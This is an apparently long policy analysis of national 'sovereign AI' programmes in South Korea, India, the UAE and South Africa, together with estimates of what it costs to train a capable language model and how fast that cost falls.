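Access to the strongest version remained restricted after the controls ended. When Anthropic upgraded both models in September, anyone could buy Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and life sciences could use Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

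A country that trains its own models to escape controls on foreign ones still needs advanced AI chips, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its controls on those. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. The department cited the risk that buyers would divert chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

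### How other governments reacted

France acted first when its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that the country would adopt a model built on technology from the French developer Mistral. Kim (2026) also reported in *Mythos Export Controls?* that France's domestic intelligence agency had picked a French firm to replace the American software company Palantir. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned about depending too heavily on particular models. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) reported in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* that the directive also revived the debate in India.

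Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected many more reactions to Washington's decision to cut off access because it doubted the model's safeguards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that British regulation had put safety ahead of building competitive AI, and concluded that Britain should worry less about safety.

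Most of these reactions were speeches. The EU's technological sovereignty package, which aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, came out on 3 June, before the directive, and the European Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Nearly all of the 41 new projects in the CNAS index must also have started before the directive. South Korea announced a very large programme that autumn, but its officials attributed their change of mind to the preview of Claude Mythos in April.

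### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national model project in June 2025 to build a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, gave them public support and planned to drop the weakest in stages until two remained.

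Companies do the training and share the cost. For its first entry, A.X K1, SK Telecom used government grants but obtained its own 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, and pre-trained the model for about 73 days. The model has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly nine times as much as Sarvam 30B. In return for its support, the ministry wanted models that the teams had built from scratch and other Korean businesses could use commercially. SK Telecom released A.X K1's weights under a permissive licence.

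In January 2026 the ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, and NC AI. It then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place, and dropped it in August. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the scores for the August round:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
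|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert reviews | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User reviews | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. This helped Motif little, because only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on the ministry's own benchmarks, and a team could lose more than that in the user reviews. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that Motif's model was technically outstanding but had scored lower for usability.

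This programme comes closest of those here to Alice Amsden's account of Korean industrial policy. The ministry tied its support to performance and withdrew it from some well-known companies. But the export sales in Amsden's account were a harder test than the AI contest, because expert and user reviews made up 60 of the contest's 100 points.

The contest has nonetheless produced training capacity. All four models in the August round scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, and an industry official told Nam that the project had expanded the talent pool. The government doubts whether that is enough. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, admitted in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The 95 per cent target had also become much harder to reach because the best American models had improved quickly. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, objected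 to this explanation, saying that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began.

### Korea's planned frontier project

In October the ministry announced a second programme with far more money. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Companies would have to match the state's money. The old contest continues, and the ministry expects to name its two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Each finalist can then take 1,000 chips for the year, as originally planned, or join the frontier project, which is due to start in March.

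The ministry first considered giving the frontier project to the two finalists, but Bae told parliament that giving them ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The government therefore plans an open competition, which companies outside the current contest can enter (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*). It will buy shares instead of making grants, so that the public gets some of any profit.

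Even with this money, the ministry does not expect to catch up with the leaders. Ryu called competing on equal terms with the richest American companies unrealistic and named China's best open models as the target (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

The new plan gives up much of what made the old one resemble Korea's earlier industrial policy. A ministry can drop one of five teams fairly easily, but abandoning a company it partly owns, and where it has concentrated the country's chips, will be much harder. Bae has already told parliament that failure could seriously affect the whole economy. Korea's idle heavy industry of the late 1970s is the obvious precedent.

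Industry also wants the state to be an early customer for Korean models, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). Early orders could help developers learn what users need. But if ministries have to buy Korean models whatever their quality, developers will not have to compete for those sales.

### India's subsidised computing

India spreads its support more widely. The IndiaAI Mission pays private data-centre companies to rent out chips cheaply, and by the end of 2025 it had signed up about 38,000 chips at an average price of around ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. It also picked twelve teams to build models, starting with Sarvam AI. BharatGen, a group of public universities led by IIT Bombay, received ₹235 crore (about $27 million) from the science ministry. The mission later committed around ₹1,000 crore to it, roughly ten times Sarvam's first subsidy.

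Sarvam and BharatGen both released models in early 2026, and the government presented them at its AI summit in Delhi that February. BharatGen's model, Param2, has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages. CNAS counts 11 state-backed projects in India, more than in any other country. Four of them are infrastructure programmes that began in the first half of 2026.

The mission chose its teams on the strength of their proposals, and India has no equivalent of Korea's public elimination rounds. Sarvam had a different incentive to do well, since the state's first subsidy covered only 40 per cent of the project's cost. A start-up that must fund the other 60 per cent will think hard about whether anyone wants the model. This incentive is weaker if, as Outlook Business reported, the government now offers start-ups a 100 per cent subsidy. BharatGen is under even less market pressure, because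 its members are public institutions whose budgets do not depend on selling a model.

Spreading money across twelve teams also trains more engineers and lets the government allow some projects to fail without much embarrassment. In Korea, by contrast, the vice minister came to regret the stigma that elimination had put on losing companies. But a dozen modest grants will not pay for a frontier model, and India's developers have mostly competed on languages, speech and price.

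### State institutes in the United Arab Emirates

In Abu Dhabi, the state pays for AI models and employs many of the people who make them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, built the Falcon models. It trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and the model briefly led Hugging Face's rankings of open models. The institute's later models were smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in May 2025, had 34 billion.

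In 2025, a second state institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released K2 Think, a reasoning model it had built on a Chinese base model. Foreign researchers do much of the work at both institutions, as foreign managers did in some of Gerschenkron's latecomers.

Most of the money goes on infrastructure, and foreign companies are deeply involved. The $3.54 billion cloud in the CNAS index runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Oracle operates it for an Abu Dhabi government department, and Deloitte helps set it up. The local partner is G42, an AI company with close ties to the ruling family. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, under an agreement in which both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. OpenAI and Oracle are also partners in Stargate UAE, a very large data-centre project that G42 is building.

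Abu Dhabi has published no targets comparable to Korea's 95 per cent, and the government would find it awkward to cut off an institute it owns. The move to smaller models may have been a sensible response to falling behind, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the government demanded it. Some of the firmest conditions come from Washington. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Korea's government held similar power over its own companies through cheap credit, but in the Emirates the United States holds it and uses it to protect chips rather than to improve models.

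### Programmes with a few million dollars

India is a lower-middle-income country, but its size makes it a poor guide to what most such countries can afford. Cost figures for the new entrants, such as Pakistan, are much harder to find.

South Africa, which the World Bank classes as an upper-middle-income country, has a small programme with a documented budget. The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million), according to CNAS. The project is part of AI4D, a £58 million partnership supported by British and Canadian development agencies, so foreign aid is helping to pay for "sovereign" AI.

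The centre had not disclosed details of its chips by mid-2026. A server with eight top-end Nvidia chips costs around $350,000, so the entire grant would buy about a hundred chips, less than a tenth of the number SK Telecom used for A.X K1. That is enough to run and adapt open-weight models and to teach people how training works. The university promises about 100 users in the first year and 300 across at least five institutions by the third. These targets are reasonable for a research facility and a funder could check them, but they don't require anyone to show that a model performs well. In the catch-up pattern, this is the stage before industry, when a country trains the engineers it hopes to employ later.

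### Should middle powers build at the frontier?

The main argument for a state-backed model programme is that foreigners cannot buy some AI capabilities. Anyone could get Fable 5 again after three weeks, but Mythos is still limited to vetted partners. If the best tools for finding software flaws are always restricted this way, countries without access will have to defend their power grids with worse ones. Bae expects the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without to grow much wider. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, argues on more political grounds that nobody should want a world in which two countries dominate the rest.

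Engineers working on a frontier attempt would also learn things they cannot learn from small models, such as how to keep a training run going on 10,000 chips for months. On the absorptive capacity argument, this experience could be worth paying for even if the first model disappointed.

The case for buying access starts from the cost of staying at the frontier. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and asked the government to state what it wants to achieve and by when. A country that pays for a model only once will soon have an outdated one. It will also still depend on American hardware. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS argues that national data centres mainly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology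 to another.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that the race is worthwhile even for Europe. If the best models are only a few percentage points better, she would prefer smaller, more efficient ones and alliances between like-minded countries. That premise is weaker than it was, because officials in Washington and Seoul treated Mythos as a large step up in cyber security. Her argument still holds up well for translation, office work and most public services.

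American commentators mostly want Washington to make access more dependable. CNAS urges it to become the "sovereign partner of choice". Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden leaks damaged trust in American technology, wants a proper legal process for reviewing models. Foreign governments may reasonably ask how long the next administration would honour such assurances.

Most countries would do better to buy access to foreign models and keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve than to run a frontier programme. This protects them against a sudden cut-off at a tiny fraction of the cost and leaves more money for getting AI into hospitals and schools. The reserve model will be worse than the best foreign service, but so would almost any model they could train themselves.

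South Korea is a harder case, because it has the companies, engineers and money to make a serious attempt. Yet its target is to match China's best open models, which Korean firms can already download. If the project succeeds, its main benefit will be protection in case Chinese developers stop publishing their weights or Korean agencies decide they cannot trust Chinese models. That protection could be worth 4.7 trillion won, but it will last only as long as the government keeps funding new models.

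## What it costs to train a capable model and how fast the cost falls

South Korea plans to spend $3.48 billion of public money on its frontier project, while the Chinese company DeepSeek said its V3 model cost less than $6 million to train. V3 matched some of the best American models of 2024 on many benchmarks. DeepSeek's figure covers two months' rent on the chips for one successful training run, whereas most of Korea's money will buy 10,000 chips outright. Another government's costs would depend mainly on how good a model it wants and how long it is willing to wait.

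### From parameters to dollars

Cost estimates usually start from the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations needed for training, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter.

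DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 has 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total, and that pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about fourteen times the figure for Sarvam 30B and a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

To turn compute into money, one needs to know how fast the chips work in practice. A chip in a large cluster spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so it achieves only a fraction of its peak speed. This fraction is its utilisation. The number of chip-hours is then

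chip-hours = C ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives the length of the run, and multiplying them by an hourly rent gives the cost.

DeepSeek published enough data to check this. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations a second, or 35 per cent of its peak at the usual 16-bit precision. The run used 2,048 chips and lasted 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

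Pre-training a smaller model, Sarvam 30B, would have cost even less, about $400,000 at the same speed and rent. A model with so few active parameters probably uses the chips less efficiently, but even at 15 per cent utilisation the cost would have been under $1 million.

### Could Brazil and Mexico afford it?

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, asked whether Brazil and Mexico could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, good enough for schools, legal work and public administration but not a frontier model. They priced training runs of 90 and 150 days on H100 chips and on the older A100s. The H100 runs would cost $8 million to $14 million and the A100 runs $19 million to $33 million. All four estimates were well below a ceiling of $52 million, taken from the first-year investment in a Mexican public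 internet programme.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its formula gives about 350 H100s for a 90-day run and 210 for a 150-day run, but the text lists 350 for the 150-day run. The totals match a 20 per cent allowance for servers and networking, although the stated allowance is 30 per cent. The estimated cost in Brazil is also no higher than in Mexico, despite Brazil's 16 per cent import duty. Applying the stated allowance and duty would add at most about $8 million, for a 90-day run on A100s in Brazil, and every scenario would still be under the ceiling.

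The assumed speed of the chips matters much more. Malagon and colleagues assumed 1,104 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 55.2 per cent of the H100's 8-bit peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek got less than a third of that, even though its engineers also used 8-bit arithmetic and worked hard to save time. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is perhaps a better guide to what a national programme can expect. Its 73-day run implies between 204 and 307 TFLOP/s per chip, depending on how many chips were running.

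The table applies these speeds to a model of V3's size. It uses the paper's price of $33,000 per H100 plus the stated 30 per cent for other equipment, and leaves out import duty. The first row keeps the paper's slightly lower compute budget of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Basis for chip speed | TFLOP/s per chip | Chips for 90 days | Hardware cost | Chips for 150 days | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
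| Malagon and colleagues | 1,104 | 350 | $15 million | 210 | $9 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 343 | 1,230 | $53 million | 740 | $32 million |
| A.X K1 | 204–307 | 1,380–2,070 | $59–89 million | 830–1,240 | $35–53 million |

At DeepSeek's speed, the cost of the 90-day run just exceeds the ceiling in Mexico, and import duty would raise it to about $61 million in Brazil. The 150-day run stays under the ceiling in both countries. The paper's main conclusion therefore still holds for the slower schedule, but the cost is nearly four times the paper's figure.

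The paper's finding that A100s are much worse value is less reliable, because it compared the H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision with the A100's at 16-bit. At 16-bit precision, an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 and, at the paper's prices, nearly three times as expensive.

Malagon and colleagues call training time a "policy lever" because a longer run needs fewer chips. This helps a government that buys its chips, but one that rents them pays for the same number of chip-hours either way. A long run also risks producing a model that is out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. The hundred or so chips that the University of Cape Town's grant could buy would take three years to pre-train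 V3.

Buying the cluster rather than renting it explains most of the difference between $53 million and DeepSeek's $5.6 million. The buyer keeps the cluster after the run and could use it for several years. A government that expects to train only one model should rent if it can find a provider. At the IndiaAI Mission's average price of ₹65 per chip-hour, an Indian start-up would pay about ₹18 crore ($2 million) for all of V3's chip-hours, and taxpayers would cover the rest of the cost.

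### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek stated that its $5.576 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, which usually cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest of the spending went on trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If V3's final run had a similar share, the research computing behind it cost between $25 million and $58 million.

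Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies about whether a latecomer can skip many of these experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share seems to suggest that it can, but that share depends heavily on the company's video models. Without them, it drops to about 12 per cent, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the video models' research costs. Z.ai was also behind the frontier and split its spending much as OpenAI did.

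A country that owns its cluster can run experiments on the same chips as the final training run, so experiments lengthen the project as well as adding to its cost. If the final run takes 150 days on a 740-chip cluster and is only a fifth of the work, the whole project would occupy the cluster for about two years.

Training runs can also go wrong. V3's was unusually smooth, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. But DeepSeek (2026) reported repeated "loss spikes", sudden jumps in the model's errors, while training V3's much larger successor, V4. Returning to an earlier version helped only temporarily. The engineers eventually found two techniques that kept training stable, one of which slowed the run by about 20 per cent whenever it was active.

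Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's chip-hours, but that figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would need, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the 5,000 hours exclude the compute used to make R1. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then combined their abilities in one model.

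Staff cost less than computing, at least for companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on computing than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The balance may differ in a small programme with cheap or subsidised chips. Fifty researchers paid $150,000 each, roughly a junior salary at DeepSeek, would cost $7.5 million a year, more than the rent for V3's final run.

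Sarvam AI's budget provides a rough check on these estimates. The size of the state's first subsidy implies that the whole project cost about ₹247 crore ($28 million). That covered both Sarvam 30B and the larger 105B model, but it is still many times the likely cost of renting the compute to pre-train Sarvam 30B.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A country that cannot afford to train a model today may be able to afford to train an equally good one in a few years. Chips are improving, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Developers also find better methods and data, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. These savings are larger but much harder to measure.

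In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. If chips also kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, it would cost less than $6 million.

Other estimates from about the same time were similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold improvement a year, and cites a study of open models that found about threefold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

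Newer estimates disagree much more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found an improvement of only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis index.

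| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Cost of a $100 million model after two years, at constant chip prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | $39 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | $12.5 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | $1 million |
| MIRI | 60-fold | $28,000 |

Part of the disagreement is about which savings to count. Gundlach leaves out better training data, which may be the largest source of savings. MIRI includes anything that helps a later developer reach the same score, such as copying a stronger model's answers. This is closer to a latecomer's position, but it also counts tuning a model to the benchmarks as a saving.

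The data are also thin. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this with as few as three models per line, and warned that careless use of the method could show a more than 200-million-fold (5¹²) improvement a year. The statistical models have problems too. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI piece, accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated.

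Small developers may gain less than any of these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew from about sixfold in a tiny run to 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. The paper extrapolates from runs of up to 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³, so its evidence is suggestive at best. If the paper is right, India's and Korea's larger models are big enough to benefit, but a university running small experiments may see little of the improvement.

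DeepSeek's own models show how much capability can improve without an increase in estimated training compute. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. V3 was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek rates V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, as comparable to GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks, though weaker on knowledge. Better post-training probably explains much of the gain, and the 6ND estimate excludes the compute used for it.

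A three- to tenfold improvement each year seems a reasonable working range for a national programme. The lower figure allows for weaknesses in the evidence, while the higher one gives some weight to better training data and post-training, which the older estimates largely missed.

### The price of using a model

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is what a user pays to run a model on a task, which people often confuse with the cost of training one. The price of use can fall quickly even when training does not get much cheaper.

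Developers often spend more on training a small model so that it will be cheap to run. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, has about a third as many active parameters as V3, so it does about a third as much arithmetic per token, leaving aside the extra arithmetic needed for long documents. But DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens, so its pre-training took about three-quarters as much compute as V3's.

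As training gets cheaper, a government can more easily afford a domestic model, but it has less reason to build one if foreign models also become cheaper to use, because they are then harder to compete with.

### The rising cost of the frontier

The best models are getting more expensive to train, even as the cost of matching older models falls. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. These figures are consistent, since chips improve by 49 per cent a year and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2024, estimated that the cost grew 2.4-fold a year.

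Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train. The table shows the cost of matching it later, based on Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, and the cost of staying at the frontier, based on Epoch AI's current estimate.

| Years from now | Matching today's best model | Training the best model of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $35 million | $350 million |
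| 2 | $12.5 million | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $4.4 million | $4.3 billion |

After two years, the frontier model costs about a hundred times as much as the one that merely matches the old standard.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 150 times as much as DeepSeek's V3. At DeepSeek's chip speed and rental price, it would cost around $800 million. Training compute does not always increase from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* discusses one case in which OpenAI used less for the newer model.

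Total spending shows the gap better than the cost of single training runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending was growing about fourfold a year. Some of it went on serving customers rather than on research. Even so, the entire budget of South Korea's frontier project, including required company contributions, would cover only about two months of it.

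### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the clearest account of how these trends fit together. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money spent on training compute, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into compute, and f_a converts compute into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given sum buys, which they call the performance effect.

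The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the companies with the most money use each fall in cost to build better models, so they usually discover new capabilities first, and everyone else gets them later.

The delay depends on the budgets and the rate of progress. Suppose a leader first reaches a dangerous capability with a $1 billion training run, and a national programme can spend $50 million. The cost has to fall twentyfold, which takes ln(20) ÷ ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. That is just under three years at Ho and colleagues' rate, about sixteen months at tenfold a year, and more than six years at Gundlach's rate.

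If the leader spends more, the capability appears sooner, but the national programme can't afford it any earlier unless the extra spending also speeds up research that others can copy. Heavy spending at the frontier can therefore give the world more time to prepare for what followers will later be able to build. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to use this time to test their models and strengthen defences. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design.

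In the basic model, everyone's budget stays the same and everyone learns about new methods at once. In practice, leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and become more secretive, and both changes widen their lead. OpenAI, for example, published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. But the lead matters less once a model is good enough for a particular task. Banks do not need ever-better software to read handwritten digits, and a criminal may not need the best model.

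Followers copy the leaders a good deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several developers also matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But the article argues that imitation is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, partly because the leaders can copy their rivals too.

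As capable models take less compute to train, a fixed compute threshold covers less of the danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may have to keep lowering their thresholds until the runs are too small to monitor. With compute needs halving every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, the EU's threshold, would need about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. SK Telecom has already used more than the smaller amount to train A.X K1.

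### Chips, power and people

Even a government with enough money may not be able to get the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, and demand still exceeds supply. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power.

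But a model of V3's size can be trained on twelve hundred H100s, less than a thousandth of the computing capacity of the largest known data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five biggest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so some of the rest may be available to rent. Permission may be harder to get than the chips. Malagon and colleagues concluded that export controls were not the bottleneck, but Brazil has since joined the countries whose chip imports need an American licence.

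Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, but a cluster still needs a suitable grid connection. Malagon and colleagues treat 1 megawatt as the practical limit on what a university or urban industrial park in Querétaro or São Paulo can draw without extra permits or new equipment. On their figures for power and cooling, 1,230 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts and 740 would draw about 0.7, so the slower schedule, which uses 740, avoids some delay as well as expense. Ten thousand H100s would need about 9 megawatts, close to the 10 megawatts at which they expect a city site to need its own substation.

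Skilled engineers are probably the hardest of the three to find quickly. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Few finance ministries would approve such salaries for recent graduates. A weaker team also needs more chips. If the lower estimate of A.X K1's speed is right, SK Telecom needed about two-thirds more chip-hours than DeepSeek for the same amount of arithmetic, though differences in the models' design may explain part of the gap.

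Some of that skill is free, because DeepSeek published the techniques that stopped V4's loss spikes. But the company said it did not fully understand why they worked, so a team that copies them will need engineers who can work out what to do if the spikes come back.

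## What followers learn from fine-tuning, distillation and training from scratch

How a national programme makes its model largely determines whether it produces engineers who can rescue a failing training run. One test of training capacity is whether the same team could train its next model without foreign engineers, a foreign base model or a stronger foreign model to copy from. The test excludes hardware because almost every programme would still need Nvidia chips.

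### Fine-tuning a foreign model

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts 50 model projects in the CNAS index, which Pablo Chavez co-authored, as of January 2026. Forty of them disclosed how they built their models. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a base model disclosed 36 uses, because some disclosed more than one.

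| Base model | Developer | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper, for speech recognition | OpenAI (US) | 3 | 8% |
| Other | | 1 | 3% |

CNAS still ranked Llama first in August, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second. American companies supplied about three-fifths of the foreign base models, slightly less than in January. Hardly any programme used Chinese models before 2025, but programmes in six countries now do.

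SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is a well-documented example of the work involved in adapting existing models. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (*SEA-LION*, 2025) built version 3 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. They first continued pre-training on 200 billion more tokens, of which 55 per cent were in Southeast Asian languages, 25 per cent were in English and 20 per cent were code. They chose this mixture with the help of small trials of 10 billion tokens each. They then trained the models on millions of example questions and answers. Finally, they merged several related models by combining their parameters into one model.

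The continued pre-training took six days for Llama and ten for Gemma on 64 H100 chips rented from Amazon. At the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed, those runs would cost about $18,000 and $31,000. Meta trained the original Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as the continued pre-training used. On SEA-HELM, a Southeast Asian benchmark, the Llama version's average score rose from 41 to 62 and the Gemma version's from 55 to 69.

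The team also learned from a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The extra pre-training eroded Llama's ability to follow instructions, and the engineers restored it partly by merging the original model back in. Choosing data, running 64 chips for a week and measuring the results are useful preparation for training from scratch. But the team did not have to design a model, collect trillions of tokens or keep thousands of chips working for months.

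A fine-tuned model also keeps design choices that its new owners might not have made. In September 2026 Singapore released version 4.8 of SEA-LION, which was built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and kept its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. Text in those languages therefore takes more computing and fills the model's working memory sooner, and extra training data cannot fully make up for this. The engineers kept the tokenizer because changing it would have meant altering parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained.

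Foreign assumptions can enter through the data too. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy tested a model for traditional Chinese that gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's national day. Chavez (2024) writes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that training data from China probably made such mistakes more likely.

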